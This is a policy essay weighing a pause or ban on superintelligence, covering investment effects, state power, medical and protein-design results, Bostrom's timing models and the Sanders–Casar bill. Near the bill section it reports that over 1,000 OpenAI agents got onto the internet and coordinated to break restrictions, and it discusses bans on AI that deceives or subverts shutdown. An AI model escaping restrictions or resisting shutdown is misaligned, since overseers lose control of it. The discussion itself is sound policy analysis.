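Some people who want superintelligence worry that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-term trend toward more powerful chips. The other is investment, which works faster but depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum, investors would leave, and the field would enter an "AI winter" with only Moore's law driving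 progress. As evidence that investors scare easily, wolajacy cites the market's reaction to the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The essay's other premise is wolajacy's value judgment that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction. The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "If no one builds it, everyone dies", presumably meaning that people now alive will otherwise die of old age and disease.

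Matthew Barnett made a related argument three years earlier in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He compared AI with human cloning and heritable changes to the human genome, both of which governments banned. He thought it unclear whether they would ever lift those bans while they could still enforce them, and he saw a considerable chance that a pause on AI would become a permanent ban in practice.

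In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, finds it hard to understand the worry that a pause could become permanent. She compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and questions why the present generation should trust itself so much more than later ones to make the decision.

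Barnett's examples are a better argument than wolajacy's economics. An investment crash could delay AI for years, but past AI winters ended. Moore's law would also make a restart cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in ten years, which a developer could pay without an investment boom.

Companies would also keep some of their income during a frontier halt, because they could still sell access to existing models. Ralston (2026), a former head of the startup investor Y Combinator, accepts in *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, that stopping might cause short-term economic pain, but he points out that people are only beginning to use what today's models can do.

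Human cloning shows that a ban can last without help from markets. But governments and companies want AI far more than they wanted cloned humans, so they would put much more pressure on whoever could lift an AI ban. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the limits could rise only if both the United States and China agreed, which makes a very long halt easier to imagine.

A shorter pause could avoid some of the problem. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company could stop training and move its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. The company would resume training if other developers didn't follow. Irving was answering a post by Scott Alexander against unilateral pauses. His design is for a company rather than a treaty, but it shows that a training program can be stopped without being dismantled.

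Other critics fear the opposite, that progress would restart too quickly. During a pause, companies might keep buying chips to serve their customers, and researchers might keep finding better algorithms. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year, and better algorithms double what each chip can do every year. After three years, a developer could start a training run with 64 times as much effective computing power as before (8 times as many chips, each 8 times as productive). Developers would skip the models that would have come in between, and people would lose the chance to learn from those models' smaller failures.

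People in this debate call the accumulated potential an overhang. Barnett listed it among the foreseeable downsides of a brief pause, and Carlsmith worries that it could harm a civilization that hasn't had time to adapt. He adds that governments can restrict access to computing power more easily than research into algorithms. Any chips that a halt fails to control therefore become more dangerous as the algorithms improve.

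These two objections are hard to raise against the same pause, because companies won't be buying huge numbers of chips if investors flee. A short pause is more likely to produce a jump in capabilities, and a long one is more likely to produce an AI winter, although algorithms could keep improving during either pause. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limits in small steps, so that developers would have to train intermediate models.

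A superintelligence-only ban would do much less damage to investment, because companies could still train and sell better models. Some investors who had been counting on superintelligence might leave. But wolajacy's moral argument applies to this ban in full, because the ban forbids exactly what wolajacy wants.

The overhang would be different under a ban on superintelligence alone. Companies would keep releasing more capable models, so society would adapt gradually, and there would be no years of missed progress to make up when the ban ended. But many developers might end up with systems just short of superintelligence, along with the chips and algorithms to go further, and a company that broke the ban would then need only a little more progress to build it.

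### State power over computing and research

Critics from both camps can object that a government strong enough to enforce a pause would itself be dangerous. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the controls might grow. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones. It might also have to decide what scientists could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the state's power over what people may build and study would expand permanently, because other technologies with both good and bad uses will follow AI. They challenge advocates of strong intervention to say where they would draw the line, including whether they would restrict AI researchers from moving between countries.

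They also describe two earlier attempts to control information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Congress later passed a narrower version. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Suppressing it would have done a lot of harm, although nobody at the time thought encryption software might kill everyone.

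Carlsmith thinks societies should build the ability to restrain AI, but he worries that many international arrangements for doing so would concentrate power and centralize AI development. A regime that only stopped progress would be relatively simple. One that also ran safety research and approved new models would be more useful, but it would be harder to design, would hold more power, and might require its members to share algorithms and other secrets.

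*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives MIRI's side of the argument. It points out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. The treaties MIRI wants would bar governments as well as companies from building superintelligence. Enforcement could also leave most people unaffected, because developing the most advanced AI currently takes enormous numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity.

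MIRI concedes that someone might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, and says that humanity doesn't have to let this happen. But preventing it would mean restricting both improvements to chips and research into algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty would already forbid people to publish or teach some of that research. MIRI compares its proposal to a ban on chemical weapons, which makes it sound milder than it is, because a chemical weapons ban restricts much less of what scientists can study.

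Supporters of a pause can also reply that uncontrolled development might concentrate power even more. A company that controlled a superintelligence, or a government that seized it, might not need voters, workers or soldiers to get its way. The Sanders and Casar bill reflects a related fear and would ban AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Inspectors can abuse their powers too, but courts and elections have at least some chance of stopping them. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but people who think it isn't coming will see the inspectors' powers as the only real danger.

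In theory, a frontier halt gives the state more power, because it restricts far more training and research. A superintelligence-only ban would allow most of that work, but inspectors would still need to examine the leading companies closely to judge how near they were to building superintelligence.

The narrower ban could require more surveillance over time because chips and algorithms would keep improving. A government that began by inspecting a few giant data centers might later have to watch thousands of small ones. Someone who fears state surveillance therefore has a reason to prefer an early halt to a narrow ban, if those are the only choices. But a halt would limit surveillance only if it also held back chips and algorithms.

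## Whether the benefits of AI require superintelligence

People who would ban only superintelligence believe that people can get what they want from AI without it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expected people to lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence, partly because they had barely begun to use the AI they already had. By late 2026, researchers had published enough results in biology and medicine to start testing that expectation.

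Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all of AI's benefits so far have come from weaker systems. That would be true even if the largest benefits required superintelligence. The kinds of system that produced the benefits are more informative, because a frontier halt would still allow new narrow models but not better general-purpose ones.

### Narrow models

The best-known success of narrow AI is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it can't do anything else. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Many other fields now have narrow models too. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, lists more than 2,600, including models for discovering materials and forecasting the weather. The scientists surveyed for the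 study used such models about as often as they used AI coding assistants.

Some narrow models design new proteins instead of predicting the shapes of known ones. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, built one called GPT-4b micro and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. oskarpearson reports in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement* that the redesigned proteins raised markers of this change to more than 50 times the level achieved with the natural versions. The result came from cells in a dish and is a long way from a treatment, but it shows that a narrow model can contribute to research on ageing, which many people expect to need far more powerful AI.

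A compute cap could still hinder this work. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes predictable improvements from larger protein models trained on more data. If that continues, a biology lab might one day want more computing power than the cap allows, and would then need an exemption like the one MIRI's draft treaty offers for medical projects.

### A general model that designs proteins

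OpenAI announced on November 24, 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design proteins too, by reasoning about the problem and writing ordinary computer code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives details of the laboratory tests, which OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the lab, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

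The second experiment was easier because the model rewrote parts of the sequences of antibodies that already worked. Of the redesigned sequences, 128 of 182 for nanobodies (small antibodies) bound, as did 179 of 272 for fragments of antibodies used as medicines.

A specialized model may still be better at the harder task. RFdiffusion, a narrow model that designs proteins, had a reported success rate of 19% in its original paper, but that was in a different experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In a computer test of building a protein around a required structure, an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but nobody had yet confirmed those designs in a lab.

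The general model appeals to biologists because it takes instructions in plain language, which could bring protein design to labs without a specialist. This advantage doesn't show that narrow models couldn't be improved further, and the experiment that produced the 10.9% relied on them.

### A team of agents that diagnoses patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a team of AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* describes the design. The researchers turned 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated patients. They also ran a second test on emergency cases closer to what doctors usually see.

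MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Doctors who could consult textbooks and online references did so in 36%, and doctors without those references in 22%. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. A cheaper version, which ordered tests more sparingly, scored 81% on the hard cases.

The doctors were generalists working alone, but hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The study also didn't measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans to try the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but hasn't given a start date.

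The company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*, but it uses "superintelligence" much more loosely than the people who want to ban the technology do. MAI-DxO consists of agents, but they work on one tightly defined task, and a doctor could check their conclusion before treating anyone.

### What an earlier halt would have prevented

None of these results needed superintelligence, which supports the case for a narrow ban. But two of them came from general-purpose models that halting frontier development early enough would have prevented.

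| Result | Type of system | If a halt had stopped progress at GPT-4 in 2023 | If a halt had begun in late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting protein shapes with AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Designing proteins with RFdiffusion | Narrow | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Diagnosing patients with MAI-DxO | Team of agents running on general models | Possible only with weaker models | Possible with GPT-5 |
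| Designing proteins with GPT-6.2 | General model helped by narrow ones | Prevented | Prevented |

The accuracy of AI diagnosis depends heavily on the underlying models. The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft tried MAI-DxO, its system for coordinating a panel of AI agents, with models from several companies and got the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from stronger models, and Microsoft's coordination method added to it. If the signatories of the 2023 letter had secured a lasting halt at the level of GPT-4, Microsoft could still have assembled the same panel, but its diagnoses would have been less accurate.

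A halt two years later would have given up much less of the diagnostic benefit. In June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version of MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the same journal. The two scores may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that Microsoft already had most of this benefit by mid-2025.

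The loss in protein design would have been smaller still, because biologists would have kept RFdiffusion and could have built better narrow models. The loss from a halt therefore depends on when it happens and on whether a narrow model can do the same job. In medicine, a narrow model is probably a poor substitute for a general one in many tasks, such as talking to a patient about vague symptoms.

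A halt that began now would leave MAI-DxO in use, and the hospital study could go ahead. The halt would prevent benefits that nobody has seen yet. In 2023 nobody could have named the medical systems that a halt then would have prevented, and critics of a halt today can't name what it would prevent either. Their objection could still be right, but the lost benefits are hard to measure.

### Whether testing holds science back

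More intelligent AI will bring cures sooner only if a lack of intelligence is delaying them. Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. On average, the scientists thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. But nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI's output.

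Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on the same study for *Scientific American*. A chemist can get twenty ideas from a chatbot in a morning but may need months to make and test the compounds. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives the same reason why AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics.

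These are scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a funding cut. Still, if testing is the main obstacle, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over ordinary AI than people expect, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who or what designed the drug.

On the other hand, better designs reduce the number of tests needed. If a lab can test only 322 protein designs, it gets 35 that bind at GPT-6.2's success rate, and would get about 61 at the rate reported for RFdiffusion, with no extra lab work. A superintelligence might choose drug candidates so well that most would pass their trials instead of failing after years of expense.

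Other studies suggest that AI's abilities are also still a limit. Anthropic analyzed 207,000 research sessions with its model for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern. It examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The study warns that faster work on some tasks may not speed up science much if other essential tasks remain slow. Still, 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

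AI's ideas also have weaknesses. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect isn't real. Scientists need to consider this possibility, because otherwise a lab can waste years chasing an effect that doesn't exist. The study came out in June, before OpenAI released Astra, so newer models may do better.

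Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still constrained by tasks AI "may not yet be very good at", so he doesn't treat testing and intelligence as separate obstacles. More capable AI might speed up testing by running laboratory equipment or checking results. The survey is therefore good evidence that today's AI has moved the delay from thinking to testing, but weaker evidence that smarter AI couldn't reduce it. Even so, none of those improvements obviously requires a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything, since a robot that runs experiments could be quite narrow.

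### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Ending ageing may be different. If only a superintelligence could do it, then people who might otherwise have lived for centuries would die during every year of delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped start the modern debate about AI risk, develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and who has to decide whether to have the operation now or wait for a better surgeon. He prefers this analogy to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

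His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, then building it raises life expectancy when

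(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

On these assumptions, a person who cared only about their life expectancy would accept a 97% risk, but that doesn't mean Bostrom would. Few people think about their lives that way. Bostrom points out that most of us would refuse a coin flip that either doubled our remaining years or killed us immediately.

The threshold also depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a threshold of 33%. If instead people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and their yearly chance of dying stays constant, then 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 years at full value, and 40 years about as much as 18. The threshold then falls to around 44%.

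In his more realistic models, Bostrom asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. When the risk is low, the best choice is usually to go ahead at once. When it is higher, waiting makes sense, but in most cases for less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any. When the risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice in his model is never to build superintelligence.

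### A worked example

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's approximately 8.2 billion people. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths, that an unsafe one would kill everyone, and that only people alive now count. A year's delay then breaks even if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by about 0.76 percentage points.

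The exact figure is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If *d* is the share of people who die in a year, *p*₀ is the risk now and *p*₁ is the risk a year later, the two choices save the same number of people when

1 − *p*₀ = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*₁)

If the risk is 10% today, researchers would have to bring it down to about 9.3% in a year to justify waiting that long. This is a reduction of about 7%, which seems achievable if they are making any real progress. If the risk is only 1%, they would have to remove three quarters of it. People therefore have a good reason to wait if they think superintelligence is dangerous, but not if they think it is fairly safe.

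Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.76 |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| A person it saves gains 10 years, and a person killed in the catastrophe loses 40 | 0.19 |
| Ten future people count for every person alive now | 0.07 |
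| Each year without superintelligence adds a 0.1-point risk of some other disaster that kills everyone | 0.86 |
| 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's models | 2.5 |

The third row describes a superintelligence that cures diseases without stopping ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for one disease would often give them only a few more years before another killed them. A catastrophe would also kill children and young adults, who would lose far more years of life.

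The last row shows a weakness in Bostrom's models, which give everyone the same 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die much later, so the actual share who die each year is 0.76%. The models count about three times the actual number of deaths in the first year of a delay. The error is smaller for long delays, because more of those people grow old.

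Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, and the table doesn't show it. A year's delay could even make the eventual launch more dangerous, for instance if a less careful developer used the time to catch up, and people would still die because of the delay.

### Whose lives count

The future people in the fourth row have a large effect because extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his paper, which takes a person-affecting view, meaning that it considers only the interests of people who already exist. In earlier work from 2003, he showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

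When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that it left out important factors and couldn't settle the best timing overall. One reader worried that people would quote it in favor of rushing anyway. Bostrom replied in the comments that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

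A model that does consider humanity's future can still favor taking some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes as surprising how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. That is worrying if a few company leaders make the decision, since they may give their own chances of survival more weight than everyone else's.

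People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little time to wait for the benefits of AI. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favors moving faster, because the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain. But a healthy teenager, who can wait for decades, would bear much of the risk. Häggström, who is 58 and wants a halt, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

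### Whether other AI could end ageing

The calculation so far assumes that only superintelligence would end ageing. If so, everyone alive today would eventually die under a permanent ban, which is why Bostrom's threshold is so high.

Suppose that narrow models and supervised general ones, which Aguirre calls Tool AI, could also end all deaths, but five years later than a superintelligence would. A permanent ban on superintelligence would then lead to about 310 million more deaths, just under 4% of the world's population. The ban would still save lives on balance if superintelligence had more than about a 4% chance of killing everyone. If Tool AI took 20 years longer instead of five, that threshold would rise to around 15%.

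Bostrom argues that if people became confident that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Fewer people would then die over those 50 years than die in 10 years at present. He accepts that AI short of AGI could produce such a breakthrough, though he thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

He doubts that such AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But treatments from a superintelligence would face many of the same obstacles, and he assumes in his models that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Perhaps a superintelligence could simulate the human body so well that regulators would accept much shorter trials. Otherwise, its head start over ordinary AI might be fairly small, particularly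 if governments use the time to speed up testing.

### Pausing after AGI

In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This timing doesn't match either kind of pause very well. During the wait, safety researchers would learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, and the AGI could help them with the work. After a year or so, they would have made the easiest improvements, and waiting longer would bring smaller gains.

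A superintelligence-only ban could leave room for a pause like Bostrom's, since a company might be able to build AGI without building superintelligence. A frontier halt would forbid building the AGI in the first place. Scher and colleagues would reply that the danger begins when a company creates AGI, whereas in Bostrom's models the catastrophe happens at launch. The OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September was still internal. If an AGI could do real harm while it was still internal, Bostrom's pause would begin after humanity had taken much of the risk.

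His argument also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. He writes that the models don't imply any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

The harm caused by delay is a stronger argument against a frontier halt than against a ban on superintelligence alone. If general-purpose models keep improving, they may help researchers find treatments for ageing before anyone builds a superintelligence, which would reduce the harm of waiting. Under a frontier halt, researchers would have to rely on narrow models and existing general-purpose ones. Someone who puts great weight on people now dying of old age therefore has a reason to prefer the narrower ban, provided it can prevent superintelligence while general-purpose models continue to improve.

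## Whether a law can define what it bans

A ban on superintelligence can spare other general-purpose models only if developers and regulators can tell which systems it covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026, is a useful test because its sponsors had to define superintelligence in terms a court could apply.

### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23, as S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

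The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, Roll Call reports.

These conditions would give the president a lot of influence over the length of the pause. The president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

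According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the department's main jobs would be to monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycles and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies, and export controls.

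The sponsors were reacting partly to an incident at OpenAI. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A regulator that relied on companies to report such incidents would have found out even later.

### How high the bar is

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the announcement and the introduction of the bill. Their September 3 summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the introduced text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under that wording, the ban would not cover a system that only matched human performance.

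Both versions set a far lower threshold than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. The difference matters for systems like OpenAI's Astra, which Greg Brockman said might qualify as AGI.

| Definition | Whether Astra meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Sponsors' summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Yes, if Brockman is right |
| Introduced bill, as Stan describes it: beats humans in most domains or tasks | Unclear |
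| Future of Life Institute: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks | No |

The middle row is unclear because "human performance" could mean several things. Astra probably knows more law and writes better software than a typical adult, and it might well beat that person in most domains, but it is much less likely to beat the leading specialist in each one. In their summary, Sanders and Casar don't specify which humans they mean. There is also no official list of cognitive tasks, so the answer could depend on whether a court counted translation as one task or as one for each pair of languages.

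Other bills in the same Congress add to the confusion. S. 2604, which concerns how the military should prepare for AGI, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Sanders and Casar used nearly the same test for superintelligence.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, set a stricter test in a 2025 bill, S. 2938. His definition of superintelligence requires superhuman performance, the ability to operate autonomously for long periods (as Congress Docket describes it), and the ability to modify itself in ways that evade human control. A very capable system that only answered questions would probably fall outside this definition but could meet the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

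In public, Casar has defined superintelligence differently, as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. This is closer to what many people fear, but it depends on whether people can control a system rather than on how capable the system is. It would cover a crude computer worm that spread faster than people could delete it, but not a brilliant system with a reliable off-switch.

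### The precursor traits

The bill doesn't rely on its definition of superintelligence alone. It would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six such traits and that a single one is enough to make a system unlawful. From news reports and the sponsors' statements, the six appear to be the capacity to:

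- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions
- subvert commands to shut it down

The last item is an inference from an announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that the bill would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The reports that name the other five items don't include it.

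Only some of these traits are steps toward superintelligence. An AI that automates AI research or rewrites its own code could plausibly help build superintelligence. But a narrow model that designs toxic proteins might be extremely dangerous without bringing superintelligence any closer. The sponsors have good reasons to want rules for such a model, but those rules seem out of place in a ban on superintelligence.

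A court that read the list literally would also find some of the traits in many ordinary programs. A poker program deceives its human opponents whenever it bluffs, and a spam filter that learns from new messages modifies its own functions. Careful drafting could exclude both, for example by limiting the list to general-purpose systems. Resistance to shutdown is the easiest trait to justify banning, because customers have no obvious need for a product that won't turn off.

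A list of traits is easier to test against than a general definition, because a developer can check for each trait. But developers can also design around a list. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons covered some guns by make and model and others by their features, and manufacturers then sold similar guns without the listed features. An AI company could likewise train a model to refuse hacking requests and then argue that the model could no longer hack, even if users could easily undo the training.

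### Whether AI already automates AI research

The first trait matters most because it is the most likely route to superintelligence and current models may already have it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today, but it would keep accelerating only if better AI researchers could make up for discoveries becoming harder to find.

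Nobody has reported full automation, but the evidence from 2026 shows a lot of partial automation. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, progress without it would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier rate. AI therefore made progress roughly a third faster at least, and twice as fast at most, than it would otherwise have been. Doubling the rate would surely count as "greatly" accelerating research, but an increase of a third is more debatable.

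In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and a model that leads a project may still need a person to step in. The increase is harder to dismiss because Anthropic used the same method for both months.

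How these figures bear on the bill depends on what "automate" means. Claude already qualifies if the word covers any substantial part of the work, but not if it means the whole process from choosing a research question to training the next model, because people still led 74% of the work and supervised the rest. Both readings are reasonable. Factory owners say they have automated a plant even when some workers remain, but a law that carries prison sentences shouldn't depend on a loose use of the word.

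The bill also refers to what a system can do, not how a company uses it, so a company could break the law by owning a model even if it forbade its staff to use it for AI research. Tests of ability are therefore more relevant than Anthropic's figure for August. On November 20, METR reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on some tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. Coding and optimization make up a large part of AI research, though the ability to decide which experiments are worth running is harder to test.

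If abilities keep improving at this rate, the argument about current models may not matter for long. A model that led most of a company's research would have the first trait under almost any interpretation.

### Whether the bill would outlaw today's models

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw frontier models already in use, based on the sponsors' press release. The sponsors wrote that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on their list. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

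He is probably right about the text. "Possess" is especially broad, because it would cover a university that had downloaded an open model with one of the listed abilities. "Fund" could cover a pension fund that invested in an AI company. Someone who only subscribed to a chatbot would have a better defense, since the model stays on the company's computers.

The rest of the bill suggests that the sponsors intended something milder. It would have the new department grant charters for advanced AI and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if every leading model became illegal on the first day. A court might therefore read the traits narrowly, or the department might let companies fix their models instead of destroying them. But companies would have to guess which reading applied before anyone had ruled on it, and a wrong guess could lead to prison.

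Casar correctly said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A program that reads cancer scans has none of the six traits and uses far less computing power than the bill's threshold for advanced AI. But his statement doesn't answer Schlangen, because a bill can allow thousands of narrow systems and still outlaw the chatbots that most people think of as AI.

Schlangen also objects that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and its sponsors never define it. This is a minor problem for this bill, because its ban on AI that automates research would work without the phrase. It would be a much bigger problem for a bill that banned recursive self-improvement by name.

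His other objection is that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In US criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a serious and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Typical examples involve well-understood risks, such as driving at 100 miles an hour past a school. AI developers know that a large training run might produce abilities they didn't plan for, but not how likely this is. A prosecutor could argue that going ahead with almost any frontier training run is therefore reckless.

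Limiting the law to deliberate violations would create the opposite problem. A company could train the most powerful model it could afford, say it had only wanted a better chatbot, and escape punishment. Recklessness is a sensible standard if developers have a clear way to show they took enough care. For example, the law could protect developers who test a model at fixed points during training and stop when it passes an agreed limit.

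Schlangen objects more broadly that the bill would punish developers for what AI might do rather than for harm it has done. Many safety laws do this. For example, storing dynamite in an apartment is illegal even if it never explodes. A law that applied only after superintelligence caused harm could come too late, because there might be nobody left to enforce it. The comparison with dynamite is imperfect, though, because people disagree about what superintelligence would do.

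### Who supports the bill

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than the bill's permanent ban.

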